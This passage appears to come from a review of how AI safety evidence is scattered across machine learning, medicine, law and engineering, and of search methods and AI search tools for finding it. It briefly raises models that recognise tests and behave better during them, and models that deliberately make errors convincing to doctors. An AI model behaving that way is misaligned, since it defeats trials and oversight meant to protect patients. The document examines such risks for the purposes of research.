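Researchers outside machine learning appear to pay little attention to models that deceive people or escape their control, but the evidence is indirect. Bin Tareaf and colleagues sorted medical papers into 18 themes, including hallucination, privacy, human oversight and "safety guardrails", but none specifically for deception or loss of control. Any paper on either topic would be counted under a broader theme, so their figures can't show how many there are. Some researchers outside the field are interested in these topics, as the radiology review of superintelligence and the engineering papers on loss of control show.

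These subjects are also rare at the main AI conferences. Of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, only 28 had dangerous capabilities, deception, biological risk or the control of untrusted models as their main topic. Fourteen were about deception and two about control. The count is probably too low, because a paper on detecting lies from a model's internal workings could have been counted as interpretability instead. Even so, much of this research probably appears in preprints and company reports, so a doctor who read every safety paper at NeurIPS might still see little of it.

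The omission could matter in medicine. Clinical trials rely on the assumption that a system will behave on the ward as it did in the trial. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, a good result is less reassuring. Doctors have dealt with a similar problem in people, who may work more carefully when they know someone is watching, but a model could do this for reasons a trial isn't designed to detect.

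### Local and true blind spots

A local blind spot is a subject that one field neglects but another studies, while a true blind spot is one that nobody studies. Local blind spots can be a sensible division of labour if the people who need the results can get them. True blind spots are worse because even a perfect search would find nothing.

Deskilling gets little attention at machine-learning conferences, though researchers in other fields study it. Besides the colonoscopy study, Chalkidis and Søgaard describe two surveys, one of more than 600 people and one of more than 300 knowledge workers, that both linked heavier reliance on AI with less critical thinking. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants, those with AI help did better at data-science tasks but worse on technical questions about the skills involved. Much of this research relies on what people report about themselves at a single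 moment, so it can't show whether AI weakened their thinking or people who think less critically use it more.

Safety research also rarely addresses racial harm. Silva and Oduro found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities, while 77 ethics papers do. Their definitions class most research on bias as ethics, which explains some of the difference. But they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and only 3 described the harm in safety terms. Some of the others show that alignment training and toxic-language filters can disadvantage speakers of African American English, which would be useful to anyone who builds a safety filter.

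Some questions that seem unstudied have already been studied in another field. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose that chatbots should protect people's skills by asking questions instead of giving complete answers. They show three sample conversations and say the idea still needs testing, but education researchers had already tested something close to it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam, taken without it, than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this. Chalkidis and Søgaard don't cite the experiment, although it is some of the best evidence for their proposal. The students were still learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether hints would help an experienced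 doctor keep a skill.

Trials of AI agents in medicine are closer to a true gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found 678 papers on clinical agents, which can carry out several steps on their own. Only 7 of these papers (about 1%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, compared with 2.5% of papers on medical language models in general. Agents were also the fastest-growing subject in their data. Machine-learning researchers are unlikely to fill this gap, because none of the papers from computer science venues in the same data had such a design. Some trials may be under way, but a PubMed search would not find them until they are published.

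Real gaps in research may be most common where a question needs the skills of two fields. Medical researchers have tested whether doctors notice a program's accidental errors. Safety researchers study models that deliberately mislead people, but mostly with automated tests. Testing whether doctors would notice errors that a model deliberately made convincing would require both a deceptive model and doctors who agree to be deceived. Somebody may have run such an experiment, but it would be easy to miss because it could appear in either field under a name the other doesn't use.

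## Why searches miss the work and what helps to find it

When a search finds nothing, the searcher can't tell from the results whether nobody has studied the question or the search missed the work. A search can miss a relevant paper because its authors use terms the searcher doesn't know, the database doesn't cover their journal, the topic has no subject heading yet, or the references in known papers don't lead to it.

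### Different words for the same problem

Almost every field has its own name for having a person check a machine's work, and for the ways this can fail.

| Field | Terms for the check | Terms for how it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Scalable oversight, human-in-the-loop | Overreliance, miscalibrated trust |
| Medicine | Clinical decision support, clinician review | Automation bias, alert fatigue, diagnostic error |
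| Law | Human oversight, human intervention, meaningful human control | Rubber-stamping, automation bias |
| Engineering and human factors | Supervisory control, monitoring | Complacency, loss of situation awareness |

Alert fatigue means ignoring warnings because there are too many, while complacency means watching the machine too little. Someone designing an approval step for an AI agent needs research on both, but a search for "human oversight" could easily miss it.

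The opposite problem is that one word can have several meanings. "Alignment" can refer to teeth, broken bones or DNA sequences. For *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* (2021), Liu, Shapira and Yue looked up "AI" in an online dictionary of acronyms and found 164 meanings, including artificial insemination and avian influenza. They left the abbreviation out of their search.

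Sometimes no choice of search terms helps, because the relevant information appears only in the body of a paper. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) describes a search for papers with measurements of the density of silicate glass. Titles, abstracts and keywords often did not show that a paper contained the data. A trial of a diagnostic program might likewise mention how often doctors overruled it only in the results section, which a search of abstracts would miss.

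### What databases and subject headings leave out

No single database covers all four fields well. PubMed contains few legal articles and only a small share of preprints. Scopus and Web of Science include some leading law reviews but omit many others. None of the three covers posts on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum.

Reviewers also miss work because of where they choose to look. For their review of medical AI ethics, Ratti and colleagues searched Medline, Web of Science, PhilPapers (which covers philosophy) and an engineering database. They did not search a legal database, and they excluded books and policy documents because there were too many to read.

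Unpublished studies are also easy to miss. *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies* tested AI search platforms on a review of allergy trials. The platforms found 85.7% of the full articles that had a DOI (a permanent identifier for publications), but only 56.3% of all eligible trials, because they missed unpublished trials listed in registries. Anyone looking for trials of AI agents in medicine should also check trial registries.

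Subject headings solve part of the vocabulary problem, but they appear late. The US National Library of Medicine revises its headings once a year and added "Machine Learning" only in 2016, more than half a century after computer scientists began using the phrase. The library generally doesn't add new headings to older articles. Software now assigns headings to new articles quickly, so most of the delay comes before a heading exists. Searching with both headings and ordinary keywords, as Sánchez did, reduces this problem.

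### References that stay close to home

A researcher who follows references doesn't need to guess the right search terms, but the references may keep leading back to the same people. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, examined the reference lists of 250 computer science papers. About 5% of the references were to work by the paper's own authors or their co-authors, compared with about 2% of the papers that the best software picked for the same topics. Including their co-authors' co-authors raises the figures to about 12% and 7%. These differences are modest, and most of the papers in both groups were by people outside these circles. The study covered only computer science papers, so it doesn't show how often references lead to medicine or law.

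In a search that follows references, the choice of starting papers matters more than the number of steps. References in papers on reward learning lead mostly to other machine-learning papers, and following them for several more steps may not reach a radiology journal.

### How a reasonable rule removed the applied literature

*AI Safety for Everyone*, the 2025 review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, shows how several of these problems can combine. They wanted a broad view of the field and chose Web of Science and Scopus because both cover many disciplines. They searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in these steps:

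1. The paper had to contain an AI term, such as "artificial intelligence" or "reinforcement learning".
2. It also had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align".
3. It also had to contain a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "data", "online" or "delete".
4. After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers.
5. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers.
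6. They screened titles and abstracts, then read the full text of the remaining papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783, or 14%.

The word list already makes outside research harder to find. An abstract about radiologists who follow wrong suggestions gets through only if it happens to include a phrase like "safe use". A law article that mentions "algorithms" but never AI fails at the first step. The life-cycle words probably exclude very little, since they include "model" and "system".

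The published description of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search also seems to leave out a step. They got 2,666 articles from two databases, but anyone who reran the query as printed would probably get far more. Liu and colleagues found 337,174 AI articles in Web of Science for 2010 to May 2020 alone. If only one in 100 used a word such as "robust" or "safety", that would be about 3,400 articles, and the true share is surely much higher.

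Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms in their stated motivation, or that made a contribution specific to a very particular application, with no broader insight for AI safety. The last rule is sensible for a review of general methods. Without it, they would have had to read many papers on subjects such as robust fault detection in pumps.

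But the rule would probably remove the mammogram experiment, which covers one task in one specialty. The Polish colonoscopy study might also fail the motivation requirement, because it is about doctors' skills and not about making an algorithm safer. An article on who must oversee a hiring program could fail for the same reason. These papers contain some of the best evidence on human oversight, yet a careful reviewer could apply the rules correctly and still reject them all.

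Ratti and colleagues did the reverse and excluded general AI articles that didn't mention medicine. Each choice is reasonable for its own review, but together they exclude general studies of oversight from the medical review and medical studies of oversight from the safety review. A reader of both could easily conclude that nobody has connected the two subjects.

A better rule would be based on whether the finding depends on the application. The exact error rates in the mammogram experiment probably do, but people's tendency to follow a confident suggestion may not. Reviewers could also estimate how many useful papers a rule excludes by rereading a random sample of the exclusions. If they reread 100 of the 2,400 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded and found 8 useful for AI safety, that would suggest about 190 useful papers among the exclusions, though the true number could be from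 about 85 to 365.

### Expanding a query from known papers

Researchers have measured recall for search strings written by language models, for following references and for AI search tools. They have tested other remedies less directly or not at all, and most of the tests cover only one field.

One way to find unfamiliar terms is to collect them from papers already known to be relevant. Liu and colleagues did this for AI as a whole:

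1. They searched for "artificial intelligence", kept papers in computing and robotics, removed those about applications, and added the contents of 19 specialist journals.
2. They collected the keywords that appeared most often in these papers.
3. They put ten broad terms, such as "machine learning" and "neural network", into a core query.
4. They tested each of the other 204 candidate terms by measuring how far its results overlapped with those of the core query.

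For this test, they calculated a hit ratio:

hit ratio = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Here A is the set of articles the core query finds, B is the set the candidate term finds, and A ∩ B is the set both find. Liu and colleagues accepted terms with a ratio of at least 70% and rejected those at 30% or below. For each term in between, they read 25 abstracts that the core query had missed and kept the term if more than half were about AI. "Multiple kernel learning", a machine-learning method, had a ratio of 37% (259 of 694). All 25 abstracts were about AI, so Liu and colleagues kept the term.

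A search for "artificial intelligence" alone found 13,310 articles, and the expanded query found 25 times as many. The difference shows how much a single phrase can miss, but it doesn't measure recall, because Liu and colleagues had no independent list of the articles they should have found.

The hit ratio would also work badly across fields. It favours terms whose users already use the core vocabulary, but a safety researcher most needs the terms of people who don't use it. Suppose 1,000 articles mention automation bias and only 30 of them also mention AI safety. The ratio is 3%, so the method would reject "automation bias" without anyone reading an abstract. Even in Liu and colleagues' search, "computer vision" fell below the cutoff at 28.7%, although it is part of AI. Someone searching across fields should read a sample of abstracts for low-scoring terms too.

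The choice of starting papers can make a search miss relevant work, just as the rule against specific applications can. Liu and colleagues removed 818 papers on applications and left out the journal *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, so their method was less likely to pick up medical terms.

A language model can also write the query. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested this on 81 published reviews, using PubMed. At first, the queries found an average of 62% of the studies in each review, and 18 queries found none. With a better prompt for breaking the question into parts, the average rose to 87%, and only three queries found none. These figures don't show how much reading would be left, because a query can find most of the relevant studies by returning thousands of irrelevant records as well.

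*DeepConnect* (2026) presents a tool that could help with vocabulary before a search begins. The tool retrieves the 1,000 most relevant papers from each of two fields, extracts their technical terms and scores how evenly the fields use each one. A score near 0.5 means both fields use the term about equally often. The tool can show that "alert fatigue" is used mostly in one field, but a person still has to find the closest term in the other.

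### Following and mapping citations

A searcher can follow a paper's references to older work and use a citation index to find newer papers that cite it. Bainbridge's 1983 article on automation is a good starting point for finding newer work, because researchers in several professions cite it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a paper may cite the work it builds on even when the two use very different vocabulary.

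Sahu and colleagues tested the backward direction. For each of the 250 computer science papers, their system searched for related work and then followed the references of whatever it found. Keyword search alone found about 15% of the papers that the human authors had cited, and following references raised this to more than 80%.

The 80% figure came from lists of about 10,000 papers, far more than most people would read. The first 100 papers on the best system's list included 22% of the cited works, and the first 1,000 included 52%. The system also worked from the full text of a finished paper, whereas a researcher starting a project has only a question. Following references clearly helps, but this test doesn't show how well it leads a reader from medicine to machine learning.

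Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for safety research in CSET's map, which groups papers by citation links. They picked out 42 groups in which at least 5% of the papers used one of their safety keywords and at least half were about AI. After checking titles and abstracts, they kept eight groups containing 15,197 papers. Because only 5% of a group's papers had to use a keyword, this method could find many papers that used different terms.

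The requirement that half the papers in a group be about AI can exclude research from outside machine learning. A group of radiology papers on diagnostic mistakes might contain excellent studies of AI and still fall well short of half. Dropping the requirement would bring in more medical and legal groups but would mean more screening. Toner and Acharya expected that plenty of relevant papers lay outside their eight groups but did not estimate how many.

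Literature-based discovery, which grew out of Swanson's work on fish oil, can find connections that following citations would miss. But its best-known tests mostly recover known discoveries, so they don't show how many useful connections a new search would find. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) addresses the related task of finding ideas in one field that could transfer to another.

### How much AI search finds

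Search tools based on language models accept questions in plain words, so unfamiliar vocabulary should be less of an obstacle. Some, known as deep-research agents, search the web repeatedly and write a report with references. Testers usually compare the results with an existing list of papers compiled by experts.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (*TaxoBench*, 2026) gave seven agents the topics of 72 surveys about language models. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, 2026) asked seven agents to find the 19 papers behind a table on how calcium binds to a heart protein. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* compared Elicit, an AI search tool for research papers, with four published reviews on glaucoma.

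| Test | Tool | Share of the expert list found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main test | o3, the best of seven | 20.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, later test | Best of three newer agents | 25.1% |
| Romanov and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, the best of seven | 53.7% |
| *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* | Elicit | 26 of 106 (25%) |

Language models did no better in older tests. Romanov and colleagues report that *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tests in which the models missed 68% to 96% of relevant studies.

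The figures in the table depend heavily on the task. Romanov and colleagues asked for up to 20 papers when there were 19 to find, while the surveys in Zhang and colleagues' test cited an average of 53 papers on much broader topics. Expert lists are imperfect, so an agent loses marks for finding a good paper that the experts overlooked. The tools also change quickly. A newer model, Opus 5, was available before Romanov and colleagues had finished writing, but their usage limits kept them from testing it.

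Results also vary between runs. With the same instructions, Opus 4.8 found from 37% to 74% of the 19 papers, so running an agent several times and pooling the results is an easy way to find more.

AI tools can still add to an ordinary search. Lau and Golder, in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, found that Elicit missed many studies in four reviews, but most of what it returned was relevant and some was new to the reviewers. They recommend using it alongside a standard search.

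### Invented references and famous papers

Some language models also invent papers, so the choice of tool matters. In Romanov and colleagues' test, 45% of the distinct references from Qwen3.7-Plus and 29% of those from GLM-5.2 did not exist. The other five agents invented none.

Some invented references reach print. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found invented references in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 and one in 277 from early 2026. Machine-learning papers contain them too. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with a non-existent reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Readers can catch these errors fairly easily by looking up the reference, but they have nothing to look up when a search tool leaves out a relevant paper.

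The tools tend to leave out less popular papers. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real papers that ten models cited had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with medians of 50 to 100 in their fields. This comparison exaggerates the bias because people also cite famous papers more often, so a fairer baseline would be the papers that human authors cite.

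*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) compared the citation choices of models and human experts, who received the same random selections of 30 papers from a set of 120. Every model concentrated its citations on a few papers and repeatedly passed over others, whereas the experts showed no comparable pattern. A little-known law review article could therefore be at a disadvantage both when an AI tool searches and when it chooses what to mention.

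Paywalls may add to the problem. In Romanov and colleagues' test, 63% of the real papers the agents cited were free to read. Researchers with access to a university library should search its subscription databases themselves.

### The Erdős problems

The most striking successes of AI search come from mathematics. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered across papers and letters, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website. A problem marked "open" there may already have a published solution, because the label roughly means that at least one mathematician has looked for a solution online and not found one.

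In October 2025, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave GPT-5 problems from the list and told it to search for solutions despite the label. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the model found published solutions to ten of them. A 1984 paper that settled Problem 515 mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. It proved a more general result about subharmonic functions, so the obvious search terms would have missed it. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German.

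These are good examples of lost knowledge, and of a tool overcoming differences in vocabulary. But people at OpenAI at first made the finds sound like new solutions, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Later, on Christmas Day 2025, two amateurs announced an AI proof of Problem 333 and learned within hours that Erdős had settled it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

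A larger search gives some idea of how often this happens. A team led by Google DeepMind used AI to examine 700 problems marked as open and resolved 13. Quanta Magazine counts nine of the 13 as old solutions the team found in the literature, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts eight. Neither figure measures recall, the share of existing solutions that the search found, because nobody knows how many of the 700 problems had published solutions.

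GPT-5 also produced a known result without naming its source. Two researchers asked it about a problem in coding theory and received an elegant proof, then learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they later put the question to GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation, it found Alon's paper. If they hadn't heard of the paper, they might have published the proof as new. Anyone who gets an idea from a model should therefore search separately for earlier work.

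Safety research is harder to search than mathematics. A solution to an Erdős problem either answers the exact question or doesn't, while a study of radiologists answers a question about AI agents only in part. A failed search is also weak evidence that nothing exists. Suppose there is an even chance that someone has published an answer, and a search would find it 54% of the time, as Opus 4.8 did with the heart papers. After a failed search, the chance that an answer exists is still

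(0.5 × 0.46) / (0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5) ≈ 0.32

or nearly one in three.

### Shared repositories, mixed venues and people with two fields

Another remedy is to collect work in one place before anyone searches for it. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, and the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT launched in 2024, lists hundreds of risks from earlier frameworks. Both sort their entries by kind of harm or risk instead of academic discipline, so a doctor and an engineer can look in the same place. But incident reports come largely from the news, and a list of risks doesn't include the experiments that measured them. Charlotin's narrower database, which covers invented legal citations, links each entry to a real case.

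Conferences can mix fields too. The first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), held in Paris in February 2025, included technical researchers and people from law, policy and the social sciences. A shared venue may help people meet, but doesn't guarantee that they will use each other's work. FAccT and AIES already attract several disciplines, but three quarters of their papers never refer to AI safety.

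Someone trained in two fields knows both vocabularies and can tell which differences in method matter. In Chang and colleagues' review, teams with an expert from the right specialty designed realistic medical tests more often than other teams, though the numbers were small. There are too few people trained in two fields to handle every search. An hour with a law librarian or a human-factors researcher may be a good substitute when the main problem is finding the right search terms.

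Nobody seems to have tested whether repositories, mixed conferences or researchers who work in two fields help others find more relevant work. Conference organizers could test the effect of attendance by comparing people they narrowly accepted with people they narrowly rejected. If attendance helps, the accepted group should cite more papers from other fields over the next few years.

### A search protocol for one question

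Suppose a company wants a person to approve an AI agent's riskier actions. Its safety team asks how often people catch a machine's mistakes when they have to approve its advice or actions. The following protocol would take a small team a few weeks.

1. **Write the inclusion rule before searching.** Accept any study that measures how often people notice a machine's errors, in any profession and with any kind of machine. Keep legal and theoretical articles in a separate group, because they may explain why a safeguard fails without measuring how often.

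2. **Collect 20 known papers from all four fields.** Use ten as starting points and hide the other ten from whoever designs the search. The mammogram experiment and Parasuraman's study of simulated flight would be good choices.

3. **Build a list of terms for each field.** Take them from the starting papers and ask one specialist per field what is missing. A first query could be:

   ("automation bias" OR complacency OR overreliance OR "human oversight" OR "supervisory control") AND (automat* OR algorithm* OR "decision support" OR "artificial intelligence") AND (error* OR incorrect OR failure*)

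The query doesn't require the word "safety", and it includes several alternatives to "artificial intelligence" so it can find older research on aircraft and factories.

4. **Search where each field publishes.** Use PubMed for medicine, HeinOnline or Westlaw and SSRN for law, IEEE Xplore and Scopus for engineering, and arXiv and the ACL Anthology for machine learning. Adapt the query to each database, and add subject headings in PubMed. Search trial registries and the two AI safety forums separately.

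5. **Follow citations in both directions.** Start with the ten known papers and go one step backward and one step forward. Take another step only from papers that lead into a new field, or the list will soon be too long to read.

6. **Run at least two AI search agents, several times each.** Describe the question without jargon. Ask about one field at a time, and ask for little-known papers as well as famous ones. Look up every reference before adding it to the list.

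7. **Merge the results and screen them.** Treat a preprint and its published version as one study. At 20 seconds each, 4,000 titles and abstracts take about 22 hours. Give a reason for every exclusion, and have a second person recheck a random sample, especially of papers excluded as too specific.

8. **Check for the hidden papers.** If the search found seven of the ten, its recall is probably somewhere between 35% and 93%, a wide range that more hidden papers would narrow. Find out why it missed the other three, add the terms or databases that would have caught them, and test the new search on a fresh set of hidden papers. Known papers are likely to be easier to find than unknown ones, so the true recall may be lower. A capture–recapture estimate from the overlap between methods can serve as another rough check.

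9. **Stop when more searching adds little.** The team might stop when two rounds in a row each add less than 5% to the number of relevant papers, provided that no field is still missing. Save the queries, dates and failed searches so that the next team can start from them.
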